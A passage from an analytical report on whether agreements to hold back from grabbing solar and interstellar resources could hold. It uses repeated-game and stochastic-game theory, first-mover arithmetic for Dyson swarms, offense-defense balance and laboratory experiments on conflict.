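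Suppose both powers start with the same equipment and keep doubling at the same rate until they have used all the available sunlight. The ratio between them stays the same throughout. If the second power starts k years after the first, and the doubling time is d years, the first mover ends up with this share of the Sun:

1/(1 + 2^(−k/d))

The table gives the result for three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Rival starts 1 month later | 1 year later | 4 years later |
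|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50.3% | 53% | 64% |
| 8 months | 52% | 74% | 98% |
| 1 month | 67% | over 99.9% | practically all |

So a delay that hardly matters in a slow race can decide a fast one. In the forum discussion, Stone treated the five years needed to make and place collectors as essentially the doubling time, but 55 doublings at that pace would take 275 years. A commenter suggested that a one-month doubling time was possible, which would let a large starting colony take Mercury apart in about four years. Stone thought that making collectors from asteroids might take only days or weeks, though shortages of rare materials could slow this down. Waste heat might also limit the pace.

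The formula leaves out interference. Stone points out that one power could place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade those of its rivals. This might let a late starter whose collectors tolerated more heat win back some energy, or let the first mover take even more.

The share in the table is all gain only during the waiting period, when the agreement would have left the power with nothing from the Sun except what reaches Earth. If the powers would eventually have split the Sun equally, the gain from then on is only the first mover's share above half. With a doubling time of eight months and a rival that starts a year late, that gain is 24 percentage points, or almost 500 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the rival starts only a month late, it is still more than 40 million times Earth's sunlight.

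A head start matters less between the stars, where a faster probe has time to overtake one launched earlier. A probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light takes 125 years to reach a star 100 light years away. A probe at 99% takes 101 years, so it could leave more than 20 years later and still arrive first. For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, it could leave about 600,000 years later. A participant in the discussion with Christiano similarly suggested that if arrival times vary by millennia anyway, launching decades after a competitor might not lose much space on average. But if everyone's probes are equally fast and reliable, whoever launches first arrives first everywhere.

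### How long the others would wait

The commenter who objected that no capable rival would leave a year's gap was thinking of whole economies. Any power with self-replicating industry in space could presumably have it on Earth too, and would be racing to grow as fast as possible. Delaying for a year would be like a country choosing not to grow for a century.

Stone replied that the first mover needn't be the leading power on Earth. A weaker power could put all its resources into expanding in space while the others were busy competing at home, especially if it already had mines and factories in space. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because rivals with the same technology could change course as soon as they realised what was happening.

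Under a restraint agreement, each party has to keep its promise not to build only while it believes everyone else is keeping theirs. If one party cheats, the response lag is the time the others need to notice the breach, agree on what it is and get their own machines working. That last step might take weeks if they have equipment ready to launch, or years if the agreement bans the equipment, although the cheat would then have to start from nothing too.

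People disagree about how quickly others would notice someone building a swarm. Stone suggests that a builder could pose as an asteroid-mining company, turn its very thin collectors so that telescopes on Earth couldn't see them, or work on the far side of the Sun. He gives only about a 20% chance that somebody could hide the work, and not for long. Another commenter was even more sceptical, because nobody has most of the necessary technology yet, and developing it quickly would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be very hard to hide. That is a good argument about the first attempt at a swarm, but it is weaker when several powers already have self-replicating industry and a builder only needs to divert some of it.

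The swarm's slow early growth gives other powers a chance to respond. If it doubles every eight months, less than 2% of it exists four years before it is finished. If the other powers could stop the builder by force, they could notice very late and still prevent nearly all of the loss. If they can only respond by building their own swarms, they need to act much sooner, because every eight months of delay doubles the first mover's lead, even while its swarm is tiny.

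Withholding cooperation, for example by ending trade, might slow a builder that still needed imported parts, but it wouldn't stop one whose machines could make everything from asteroids and sunlight. A quick response would punish that builder sooner without reducing what it could take. The others could limit its share only by building too, which would start a wasteful race and end the restraint they were trying to protect.

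## Checking whether the gain lasts

A power that can defend the sunlight it seized keeps benefiting from that sunlight while the others punish it. The test must therefore use the lasting gain g instead of the one-time gain G.

### The constraint for a lasting gain

Suppose a grab adds g to a power's payoff in every period, starting with the period of the breach. Discounted to the moment of the breach, the gains are worth

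g + δg + δ²g + … = g/(1−δ)

The others respond k periods later, and from then on the power loses L per period. Those losses are worth δ^k·L/(1−δ). The two sums have the same denominator, which cancels, so the power keeps the agreement only if

g ≤ δ^k·L

This constraint is this report's own derivation, not a published theorem, but it uses the same arithmetic as the constraint for a one-time gain. The earlier constraint multiplies L by δ/(1−δ), which grows without limit as a power becomes more patient, while this one multiplies L by δ^k, which never exceeds 1. As δ approaches 1, the constraint becomes g ≤ L. If the loot is worth more per period than the punishment takes away, the agreement won't hold, however patient the power is.

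If L is 2, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and g is 1, the agreement holds at any δ when the others respond at once. If g is 3, it fails at any δ, however fast the response. If g is 1 but the response takes ten periods, a power with a δ of 0.9 will grab, because 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35 and the threat therefore counts for only about 0.7, which is less than g. With the same g and δ, the agreement would survive a lag of six periods but not seven.

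The next table shows the largest gain that the threat of losing 2 per period deters.

| δ | One-time gain, response next period | Gain per period, response next period | Gain per period, response after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 1.98 | 1.81 |
| 0.999 | 1,998 | 1.998 | 1.98 |

Patience helps when the response is slow, as the last column shows. When the prize is too big, patience makes things worse, because a power that cares more about the future gives up more by keeping its promise. With g at 3 and L at 2, a cheat comes out 1 ahead in every period even if the others respond at once. That gain is worth 2 in total to a power with a δ of 0.5, and 1,000 to a power with a δ of 0.999.

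Rearranging the condition gives a quick way to check someone else's version of the test. Since L is c − v, the condition g ≤ L is the same as v + g ≤ c. The left side is what a cheat gets per period under punishment, including loot, and the right side is what it got per period while it kept the agreement. If a punished cheat is better off than a loyal party, the agreement fails whatever the discount factor.

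If a power gains a billion times L once, some degree of patience is still enough to deter it. If it gains that much in every period, no degree is. Even for a power that values each doubling of energy equally, cooperation would have to be worth about 30 doublings in every period. (The gain is also smaller if the agreement would eventually have given the power a share of its own.)

A grab might bring a one-time gain as well as a lasting one. If the lasting gain and the punishment both start in the period after the breach, the condition is

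G ≤ δ(L−g)/(1−δ)

The lasting gain cancels part of the punishment. If G and L are both 2, the lowest δ that sustains restraint rises from 0.5 with no lasting gain to 0.67 when g is 1, and to 0.95 when g is 1.9. Once g reaches L, no δ is enough.

### How long the loot and the punishment last

All this assumes that the power keeps its loot for as long as the others go on punishing it. If the loot runs out after N periods and the punishment never ends, the condition for an immediate response is

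g(1−δ^N) ≤ L

If g is 3 and L is 2, the agreement holds if δ^N is at least a third, meaning that the power gives a payoff N periods away at least a third of the weight of a payoff today. If the loot lasts a century, a yearly δ of about 0.99 is enough. If it lasts as long as the Sun will, the power has to give that much weight to a payoff five billion years away.

Anyone running the test has to estimate how long a power could hold what it seized. If attackers found a way to overcome a swarm's defences within a few centuries, a patient power would again have good reason to hold back. Wear and tear is less likely to encourage restraint, since a power with self-replicating industry can replace its old collectors.

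The punishment might also end before the loot does. Suppose the others resume normal relations after T periods. The condition is then

g ≤ L(1−δ^T)

Here patience makes the agreement harder to sustain, even when g is well below L. With g at 1, L at 2 and a punishment of 20 periods, a power with a δ of 0.9 holds back, but a power with a δ of 0.99 grabs because it is willing to wait out the punishment. To deter it, the others would have to punish it for 69 periods, or for 693 if its δ were 0.999.

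A permanent gain from cheating is a problem for the punishments in Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem, which last only long enough to wipe out the cheat's gain. The more patient the cheat, the longer the punishment must be, and a perfectly patient cheat would still come out ahead after any punishment that ends.

### What the folk theorems need

The folk theorems for repeated games assume that the parties face the same game in every period, whatever they did before. In a stochastic game, each period instead has a state, such as "nobody has claimed the Sun" or "power A holds three quarters of its light". Payoffs depend on both the state and the parties' moves, and the moves affect which state comes next.

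Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, showed that patient parties can sustain a wide range of outcomes in many games of this kind too. This result supports the optimistic view of restraint only where the theorem's conditions hold. Renault and Ziliotto (2014) list those conditions in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*. The payoffs that the parties can reach in the long run and their long-run minmax payoffs must not depend on the starting state. The set of reachable payoffs must also have full dimension, much as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem.

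A grab that nobody can undo breaks the conditions about the starting state. Before the grab, the others can hold power A down to v. Afterwards, they can never hold it below v + g. What the others can hope for has also changed permanently, because A has the resources they might have shared. Game theorists call a state absorbing if play can never leave it. Renault and Ziliotto note that conditions like Dutta's rule out games with several absorbing states that have different equilibrium payoffs. "A holds the Sun" and "B holds the Sun" would be two such states.

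*The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) uses a condition that is easier to apply, which is that no single player can permanently keep the game out of any state. The current state then has little effect on the distant future, so it matters little to a patient player. Rotemberg and Saloner's cartels meet this condition, since booms come and go whatever the firms do. So does a model in which firms gain know-how by making sales and gradually forget it. A restraint agreement would meet it if the others could dismantle an illegal swarm, but the case considered here rules that out.

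Fudenberg and Yamamoto also point out that any one-shot game can be written as the first period of a stochastic game with an absorbing state. A restraint agreement is somewhere between a one-shot game and an ordinary repeated game. The powers choose again every year as long as all of them hold back, but the first successful grab settles the matter permanently.

Dutta's conditions guarantee that patience works, but a restraint agreement can hold without them. When g is 1 and L is 2, the grab is as irreversible as when g is 3, and the threat of prompt punishment still deters it. Without the conditions, the powers lose only the assurance that some degree of patience will always be enough.

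In games with absorbing states, greater patience may not even have a consistent effect. In one of Renault and Ziliotto's examples, the first player can take half of everything permanently and leave the second with nothing. If it declines, the second player gets a similar offer. If both decline, they can take turns, with the first collecting everything for some time and the second collecting everything from then on. Each will accept this only if it gets at least half of the discounted total, so the handover has to come when exactly half of that total has been collected. Because the handover can happen only between whole periods, only certain values of δ allow it. For all other values, however close to 1, the first player takes its permanent half immediately. The example is fragile, and a suitable random signal that both players could use during play would remove the problem.

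Meeting more often is sometimes a substitute for patience, because a cheater then has less time to profit before the others react. *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) studies games in which the periods get shorter, but the parties discount each year as before and the state changes no more often. The payoffs possible in equilibrium still typically depend on the starting state. The constraint for lasting gains is similar. If the powers inspect one another daily instead of yearly, g and L both become daily amounts and the comparison between them stays the same, so more frequent inspection helps only by shortening the lag.

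### When a longer future makes conflict more likely

Researchers who study war have found cases where caring more about the future makes war more likely. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon modelled two states that divide something valuable in every period while one of them is about to become stronger. Tingley sets out the model in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) and tests it in a laboratory.

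State A proposes a division, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. War costs B a fixed amount w, and the winner takes everything in all later periods. A's chance of winning is p₁ at first and p₂, which is higher, from the second period on. B goes to war immediately if

δp₂ − p₁ > w(1−δ)²

If B waits, A will later offer B no more than B could expect from fighting at worse odds. A would like to promise a better deal, but once A is stronger, nothing will hold it to the promise. Even giving B everything in the first period may not make up for what B expects to lose later. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches 0, so a very patient B would fight over any shift in power. An impatient B might accept its decline. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) treated this as one case of a wider commitment problem, in which war breaks out because a state can't commit to not using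 its future strength.

Powers in a restraint agreement probably wouldn't all grow at the same rate for centuries. A power that expected its rivals to overtake it might seize resources while it still could, even if it was content with the agreement as it stood. The constraint g ≤ δ^k·L leaves this out because it assumes every period under the agreement looks like the last. To include it, the tester should set c at what the power expects to get once its rivals have grown stronger. A lower c means a smaller L, so a declining power is harder to deter.

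The cost of staying armed can have a similar effect. In McBride and Skaperdas's (2009) *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, two rivals share a prize in each period or fight over it. Peace is possible only if both pay for arms in every period. A fight destroys part of the prize once, but it also eliminates the loser, so the winner gets the whole prize from then on and no longer needs arms. If D is the value destroyed and E is what the two sides together spend on arms per period, they fight when

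δ > D/(D+E)

With D at 30 and E at 60, the threshold is a third. Fighting causes a loss now but avoids the losses from armed peace in every later period, so the rivals are more likely to fight if they care about those periods.

Earlier work suggested the same thing. McBride and Skaperdas report that Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found that rivals spend more on conflict when they value the future more, and that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) used a model with a fixed number of periods to show how concern for the future can make open conflict more attractive than settlement.

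A restraint agreement also involves a kind of arming cost, since the powers would have to watch one another and keep equipment ready to respond. If a grab would let a power stop doing this, the resources it saves count towards g.

McBride and Skaperdas compare open conflict with an armed peace, in which each side accepts a settlement because the alternative is an immediate fight. They don't compare conflict with full cooperation backed by threats of future punishment, and they don't claim to have refuted the folk theorem. Where such cooperation is possible, they expect the conflict equilibrium to exist alongside it for at least some discount factors. But in their model the loser can't challenge the winner again, so nobody is left to punish a power that attacks and wins.

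The effect of patience therefore depends on which of the gain and the loss lasts.

| Gain from a breach | Loss from a breach | Effect of more patience |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | Lasting | Favours restraint |
| Lasting | Lasting | Makes up for a slow response, but not for a g above L |
| Lasting | One-time, or ending after a set period | Favours the breach |

Scholars have used the First World War to illustrate both the top and bottom rows. Tingley cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who argued that units facing each other across the trenches for a long time became more cooperative. McBride and Skaperdas ask why the war continued when everyone could see the stalemate and the terrible losses, and suggest that each side still hoped to dominate well into the future. Both could be right, because a day's shelling decided nothing and units could return each other's restraint from day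 to day, while their governments were fighting over a prize that the winner would keep. But this is an interpretation of one war, and historians have many other explanations for why it went on so long.

### Two laboratory tests

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier, players cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. McBride and Skaperdas applied Dal Bó's method, including his three continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, to a prize that the winner keeps.

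The 72 participants, students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs for 100 points a round. If both chose to split the points, each kept 20 per round after paying a fee of 30. If either chose to flip a coin, the computer picked a winner. In the first round, the winner got 40 points and the loser lost 30. In each later round, the winner got 100 and the loser got nothing. The students made one choice per match, before they knew how many rounds it would last.

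| Chance of another round | Average payoff from splitting | Average payoff from flipping | Students who chose to flip | Matches where both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The big change came between no chance of another round and some chance. Raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.75 made a clear difference in only one of the three sessions. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked the risk of the coin flip, and that this dislike would matter most when the flip's advantage was small.

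The experiment is weaker evidence about threats, because a split in the first round applied automatically to every later round and the students could never reward or punish each other. It mainly shows that people see the value of a permanent prize when the future is longer, and that many will accept a risky and wasteful contest to get it.

Tingley's experiment is closer to real bargaining. One player proposed how to divide a resource worth 1, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection cost each player 0.2 and led to a lottery for the resource, which the winner kept for the rest of the match. The proposer's chance of winning rose from 30% in the first period to 70% in all later ones. With these numbers, Fearon's condition for immediate war holds if δ is above 0.5. Tingley assigned 36 students to a δ of 0.3, where theory predicts peace, and 36 to a δ of 0.7, where it predicts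 that responders will reject every first-period offer.

All the students played through a full set of partners twice. On the second pass, responders rejected 51% of first offers when δ was 0.3 and 63% when it was 0.7, which is weak evidence of a difference (one-sided p-value of 0.08). The difference was much clearer for generous offers of 0.7 or more, where the rejection rates were 35% and 61%. On the first pass, the rejection rates across all offers were almost the same for both values of δ, so the students seem to have needed practice.

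These figures are far from the predicted 0% and 100%, partly because proposers offered too little. When δ was 0.3, responders should have accepted any offer of at least 0.73, but the average offer on the second pass was only 0.63, so rejecting was often the right choice even with a short future. Still, responders rejected the generous offers more than a third of the time, and the theory doesn't explain most of those rejections.

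In both experiments, the loser of a contest could do nothing more to the winner, so the experiments test the bottom row of the table, where the gain lasts but the punishment doesn't. A restraint agreement backed by the threat of permanent loss of trade belongs in the middle row, where both last. Neither experiment shows how people behave in that case.

### Is restraint a repeated prisoner's dilemma?

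In the Forethought essay described in the opening section, MacAskill twice suggests that rival states could treat agreements to slow down as repeated prisoner's dilemmas. His first example is an agreement to slow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. He worries that progress at its peak could be so fast that a country might break its promise, hoping to leapfrog its rival before being found out. But he argues that modern spying would make such a breach very hard to hide, so the countries face a repeated game, where cooperation is much easier. He also thinks leaders would mostly want to slow down, since an economy that doubles every six months would threaten anyone already in power.

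That argument is about the response lag, k. Good intelligence makes k small, which brings δ^k close to 1, but that is its only effect in the constraint for lasting gains. If g is larger than L, a breach is worthwhile even if everyone detects it immediately. MacAskill's point about leaders' preferences is more useful here, because a leader who fears explosive growth gains less from a breach, which lowers g.

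His second example, the yearly limit on new power stations, fits the repeated game better, although a country that builds too many still has the extra stations the next year. Its lead lasts only until its rival has built as many, and then both can return to the limit. The fit gets worse as growth speeds up. If capacity doubles every six months, a country that starts a year early is four times as large as its rival, and it keeps that ratio while both continue doubling at that rate.

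Root (2026) is much less hopeful about repetition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, models the United States and China racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work. The model starts as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes competition and instability worse.

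Root's subject is a race on Earth, so the result doesn't carry over directly to space. But it is what one would expect if an early lead brings a lasting advantage, since a longer game gives the leader more time to use it. In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible when the two sides also face growing shared risks, such as misuse of AI or AI that acts against its makers' intentions. A danger that would hurt a cheat along with everyone else reduces what the cheat gains from a breach, without the others having to decide to punish it.

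Permanent claims in space fit the repeated game worst, because a rival can't catch up once the sunlight is taken. MacAskill's description is more accurate for the first years of a swarm, when it is still small. If the other powers could dismantle it then, a breach would bring at most a few years' gain, and all the powers would face much the same choice again. Whether they could depends on how much force they can use before the swarm grows too large to attack.

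## Finding the worst that other powers could do

The constraint for a lasting gain, g ≤ δ^k·L, compares the loot with the punishment loss. That loss depends on how badly the others can hurt a power that already has what it wanted, and the power's minmax payoff sets the limit. To find it, list everything the others could do, work out the power's best response to each, and take the lowest of the resulting payoffs. In symbols,

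minmax payoff = min over m of [max over r of u(r, m)]

Here m is what the others do, r is how the power responds, and u(r, m) is its payoff per period.

In a hypothetical example, power A gets 3 per period under the agreement and would get 1 if it lived on its own resources with no exchange. It has seized sunlight worth another 3 per period.

| What the others do | A's best response | A's payoff if attacks succeed | A's payoff if defence dominates |
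|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on trading | Trade | 6 | 6 |
| End all exchange | Live on what it holds | 4 | 4 |
| End all exchange and attack | Defend what it holds | 0 | 3.9 |

If attacks succeed, A's minmax payoff is 0. If defence dominates, it is 3.9, which is A's autarky payoff from everything it holds, including the loot, minus 0.1 for defence. This exceeds the 3 A got for keeping its promise, so no punishment can sustain the agreement. If the loot were worth only 1 per period, A's minmax payoff would be 1.9 and the agreement could hold.

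A would also get 0 under defence dominance if it left its loot undefended, but the others can't make it do that.

More generally, let a be what the power would get in autarky from the resources it held before the breach, and d what it must spend on defence. Under defence dominance, its minmax payoff is a + g − d. The punishment payoff v excludes the loot g, so the lowest possible v is a − d and the largest possible L is c − a + d. The most the others can make the power lose is therefore what it gained by dealing with them, c − a, plus what it must spend on defence, d.

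Forcing a grabber to defend itself probably won't add much to its punishment. Suppose it ends up with half of the Sun's output, while the others have only the sunlight that falls on Earth. If they put all of that energy into weapons and the grabber had to match them watt for watt, defence would take about a billionth of its energy. After a grab that large, the difference in size protects the grabber even if defence takes as much energy as attack. Defence dominance matters more in the early years, when the two sides are still of similar size.

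The test looks very different where attack works. A power that loses everything k periods after its breach collects c + g until then and nothing afterwards, so it keeps the agreement if

(c + g)(1−δ^k) ≤ c

If c is 3, δ is 0.99 and the others respond after one period, the threat deters any gain up to 297 per period. If they take ten periods to respond, it still deters gains up to 28 per period. Under defence dominance, the threat deters no gain much above 2, however quickly the others respond. Effective attack also makes patience useful again, because the power can no longer keep what it took while the others punish it.

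### Why strong defence usually helps

In international politics, strong defence is usually considered a good thing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic argument. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so even states that only want to be left alone may arm against one another. This problem is much smaller when territory is easier to hold than to take, because a state can then make itself much safer while making others only slightly less safe. If the states are also of roughly equal size, aggression becomes nearly impossible, and the lack of a world government matters less.

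Jervis also argued that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is more likely when the gain from cheating (g in the test) and the loss from being the only one to hold back (s) are small, and the loss when cooperation breaks down (L) is large. Strong defence mainly reduces s. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do, and doesn't have to cheat out of fear. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island and politically stable. Austria, by contrast, had strong neighbours on every side and claimed a right to interfere in their politics.

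*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* supports part of this with a later model, in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defenders have a large advantage, because modest forces can then keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they then pay for large forces and also fight large wars. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be quicker and cheaper.

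Assadi applies a similar idea to the very long run, where competition could push the world towards a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Farmers could support larger populations and so tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. A group with a strong enough defensive advantage could ignore its competitors and decide what happened to its own part of the future without anyone else's agreement.

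Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farming peoples didn't yet have the ships to reach them. Space might eventually offer similar protection, if only because its expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. But Assadi is unsure whether technology will favour defence in the end, or whether people would give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future.

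### Protecting a claim that nobody has made yet

These arguments concern places that somebody already holds. The sea protected the Andaman Islanders because they were already there, and would have protected any other people who settled the islands first. Defence dominance would likewise protect whichever power claimed the stars first, even one that broke an agreement to do so.

Jervis noticed part of this problem. An attacker that can put up defences quickly may keep the territory it took in an initial victory. This is why Britain and France found it so hard to push Germany out of France in the First World War. A power that grabs unclaimed sunlight could defend it in the same way, without needing to win a battle first.

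For Jervis, the best situation is when a state loses little if others cheat it but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down. Strong defence usually helps create this situation, but it may do the opposite when resources are unclaimed. This is because a power that holds back while another launches can permanently lose its whole share, whereas the power that launched loses only the benefits of exchange.

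Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building, and Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. A restraint agreement is meant to secure that option, and the memorandum shows how easily planners can overlook it.

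A power may also have things to lose that defence dominance in space doesn't protect. Jervis writes that a state with little to lose from a breakdown leaves the others "few hostages for its good behavior". Before the First World War, Germany's overseas colonies and trade were hostages that Britain could take in any quarrel. A grabber's cities might also be hostages, since missiles could presumably reach them even if nobody could reach its swarm. A power that cared mainly about its people on Earth would then have a much lower minmax payoff than the autarky calculation implies.

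However, the threat would be hard to believe if the grabber could retaliate in kind, and a grabber that foresaw the threat could first move whatever it most valued into space. Anyone running the test should therefore list what the grabber holds in each place and identify which of those holdings the other powers could still reach.

Defence dominance also comes in degrees. Suppose that in each period there is a chance p that the power loses its loot for good, while the others go on withholding cooperation whatever happens. If they respond at once, the power keeps the agreement if

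g ≤ L(1 + δp/(1−δ))

| Chance per year of losing the loot | Largest gain deterred, δ = 0.99 | Largest gain deterred, δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × L | 1 × L |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × L | 2 × L |
| 1 in 100 | 2 × L | 11 × L |
| 1 in 10 | 11 × L | 101 × L |

Even a modest risk of losing the loot matters to a patient power. But if g is a billion times L, a power with a δ of 0.999 would grab even if it were sure to lose the loot after one year.

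### Whether space would favour the defender

In one online discussion about competition for space, a commenter put the chance of defence dominance at about 80%, where defence dominance means roughly that whoever reaches resources first can defend them against others with little effort. The main reason is distance, since reaching anything in space takes a lot of time and energy. A power already there could stay safe by devoting a small fraction of its resources to defence, unless an attacker devoted far more.

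The same commenter raised the strong counterargument that the most efficient structures may be vulnerable because they can't dodge fast enough. A power might then have to give up these designs to be safe, so defence would take a lot of resources after all.

A Dyson swarm might be such a target. The argument from distance is also weakest inside the solar system, since sunlight takes only eight minutes to reach Earth. It's quite possible that distant stars will be easy to defend while a half-built swarm is not. That would be good for the agreement, because a grabber would probably want the Sun first.

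Uncertainty about defence dominance does little to restore deterrence, however. Suppose a power believes it has an 80% chance of keeping its loot permanently and a 20% chance of losing it at once. If it cares only about the average outcome, the largest gain that the threat deters rises from L to 1.25 times L. But a more cautious power might be put off by a 20% chance of failure, especially if it would lose its home as well.

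The balance between attack and defence may also change as both sides invest more, a possibility Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. In their model of an invasion, the defender has to guard every point on a front, while the attacker can choose where to concentrate. Each point has room for a limited number of troops, and an attacker needs more troops than the defender to break through. The next table applies their formula to a front with ten points, where the attacker needs twice the defender's numbers. The table measures forces in units of the largest force that fits at one point.

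| Size of each side's army | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

Small armies leave gaps in the defense, so as both armies grow, more attackers get through at first. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front, none do. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in cyberattacks, where the points to defend are undiscovered flaws in software. If a system has ten flaws and each side independently finds five, the attacker will know of 2.5, on average, that the defender has missed. If each side finds all ten, the attacker has none left to use. Cyberattacks matter in space because an attack on the software that runs a swarm travels at the speed of light and doesn't need rockets.

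The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover every line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in one another's way. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 90% of the time, 10 missiles get through in an attack of 100 and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000, so a ship's defender is worse off when both sides build more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones that hover and coordinate might do better, but are far from certain.

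A swarm resembles the ship in that projectiles could come from many directions. But a few hits can sink a ship, while a swarm consists of a vast number of separate collectors. If the swarm and both arsenals all grew tenfold, and 10% of projectiles still got through, they would destroy the same share of the swarm as before.

Garfinkel and Dafoe were writing about war on Earth, so applying their models to space is speculative. Still, the models give a reason to work out the minmax payoff separately for different stages of a grab. A young swarm has few defenses, and the other powers may still be as strong as its builder, so the builder's minmax payoff could be close to zero. Some years later, that payoff could be what the builder would get from autarky on most of the Sun's output.

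Another danger is destruction that no defence would stop. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Jordan Stone has catalogued many ways one civilisation might bring down all the others within its reach, though it's scientifically uncertain whether any of them is possible. These dangers are compatible with the commenter's definition of defence dominance, because they win no resources for anyone.

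The threat of a catastrophe doesn't lower the credible minmax payoff if the catastrophe would also destroy the power that caused it. A threat to destroy a galaxy over a stolen star isn't credible if the punisher lives in that galaxy. Such dangers may mainly increase what everyone has to lose from uncontrolled settlement.

### Racing for what is left

If the other powers can't take back the resources one power has grabbed, they can still claim whatever it hasn't reached. This threat is credible because, in the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, once A grabs, B does better by grabbing too.

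How much a race limits the grabber depends on how many others join it. The earlier formula for the first mover's share assumed one rival. With n powers that start with the same equipment, the one that starts first ends up with

1/(1 + (n−1)·2^(−k/d))

of the Sun's output, where k is the others' delay and d is the doubling time. The next table gives the share for ten powers, which would each get 10% in an equal split.

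| Doubling time | Others start 1 month later | 1 year later | 4 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10.1% | 11% | 16% |
| 8 months | 11% | 24% | 88% |
| 1 month | 18% | 99.8% | practically all |

With a doubling time of eight months and a delay of a year, a grabber would take 74% against one rival but only 24% against nine. Racing is therefore a much better response when many powers have equipment ready to use. Even so, 24% is 14 percentage points more than an equal split, and that extra share is roughly 300 million times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

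A race doesn't punish a power that only wants its share sooner. If all ten powers started at nearly the same time, each would get about a tenth of the Sun's output straight away, instead of at the end of the long reflection. A power that saw no value in the reflection might be happy to start a race, even if it expected a tie. The others would then have to punish it by withholding cooperation.

Racing can also waste much of the prize. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, described a wave of colonists who settle around stars, build up their resources and send out "seeds" to stars further away. If nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, selection determines how the colonists at the front behave. Those who stop to use resources for anything other than spreading fall behind, so only colonists whose methods give the highest sustainable average speed stay near the front,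 whether or not they chose speed as a goal.

A simple contest shows how large the waste could be. Suppose n powers compete for a prize worth R, and each gets a share equal to its share of the total spending. A power that spends x when total spending is X gains Rx/X − x. If each spends the amount that is best for itself given what the others spend, each spends R(n−1)/n², for a total of R(n−1)/n. Two powers would waste half the value of the prize, and ten would waste 90% of it.

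That result assumes that extra spending always buys a larger share, which may not be true in space, because no probe can exceed the speed of light. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy. The higher speed saves 11 months on a journey of 100 light years and nearly 23,000 years on a journey of 2.5 million light years, so powers competing for distant galaxies might still think the extra energy was worth using.

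Forethought says it is quite unclear how much a race would waste, partly because nobody knows whether a power could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to launch probes. In the worst case, the race could use up much of the value and favour "locust" value systems, whose only goal is to acquire and consume resources.

*Space races* gives a reason to doubt that Hanson's selection effect would be so strong. His colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If probes travel directly to distant galaxies, there are few generations and the launches need limited resources. However, the long-range model behind that argument wasn't optimised for speed, and *Space races* notes that competition might lead to different strategies.

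Waste can help the agreement. Before counting waste, the grabber would get 24% of the Sun's output by racing and 10% by waiting. If the race wasted more than 58% of the resources, the grabber would end up with less than 10%. A patient power that foresaw this would rather wait, provided it trusted the others to wait and to divide the resources equally afterwards. A power that didn't trust them would still launch, because holding back while the rest raced would leave it with even less.

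### Delay and detection

The other powers can respond to a breach only after they learn of it, and Forethought argues that this takes far too long over millions of light years. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave punishment to others.

Trade has the same problem. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth promises to use some of his resources as Andy wants, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, promises to do the same for Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his promise for about two million years before he finds out. The news may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners. Forethought concludes that enforcement must be local and must prevent violations, and it proposes an AI guard on every probe.

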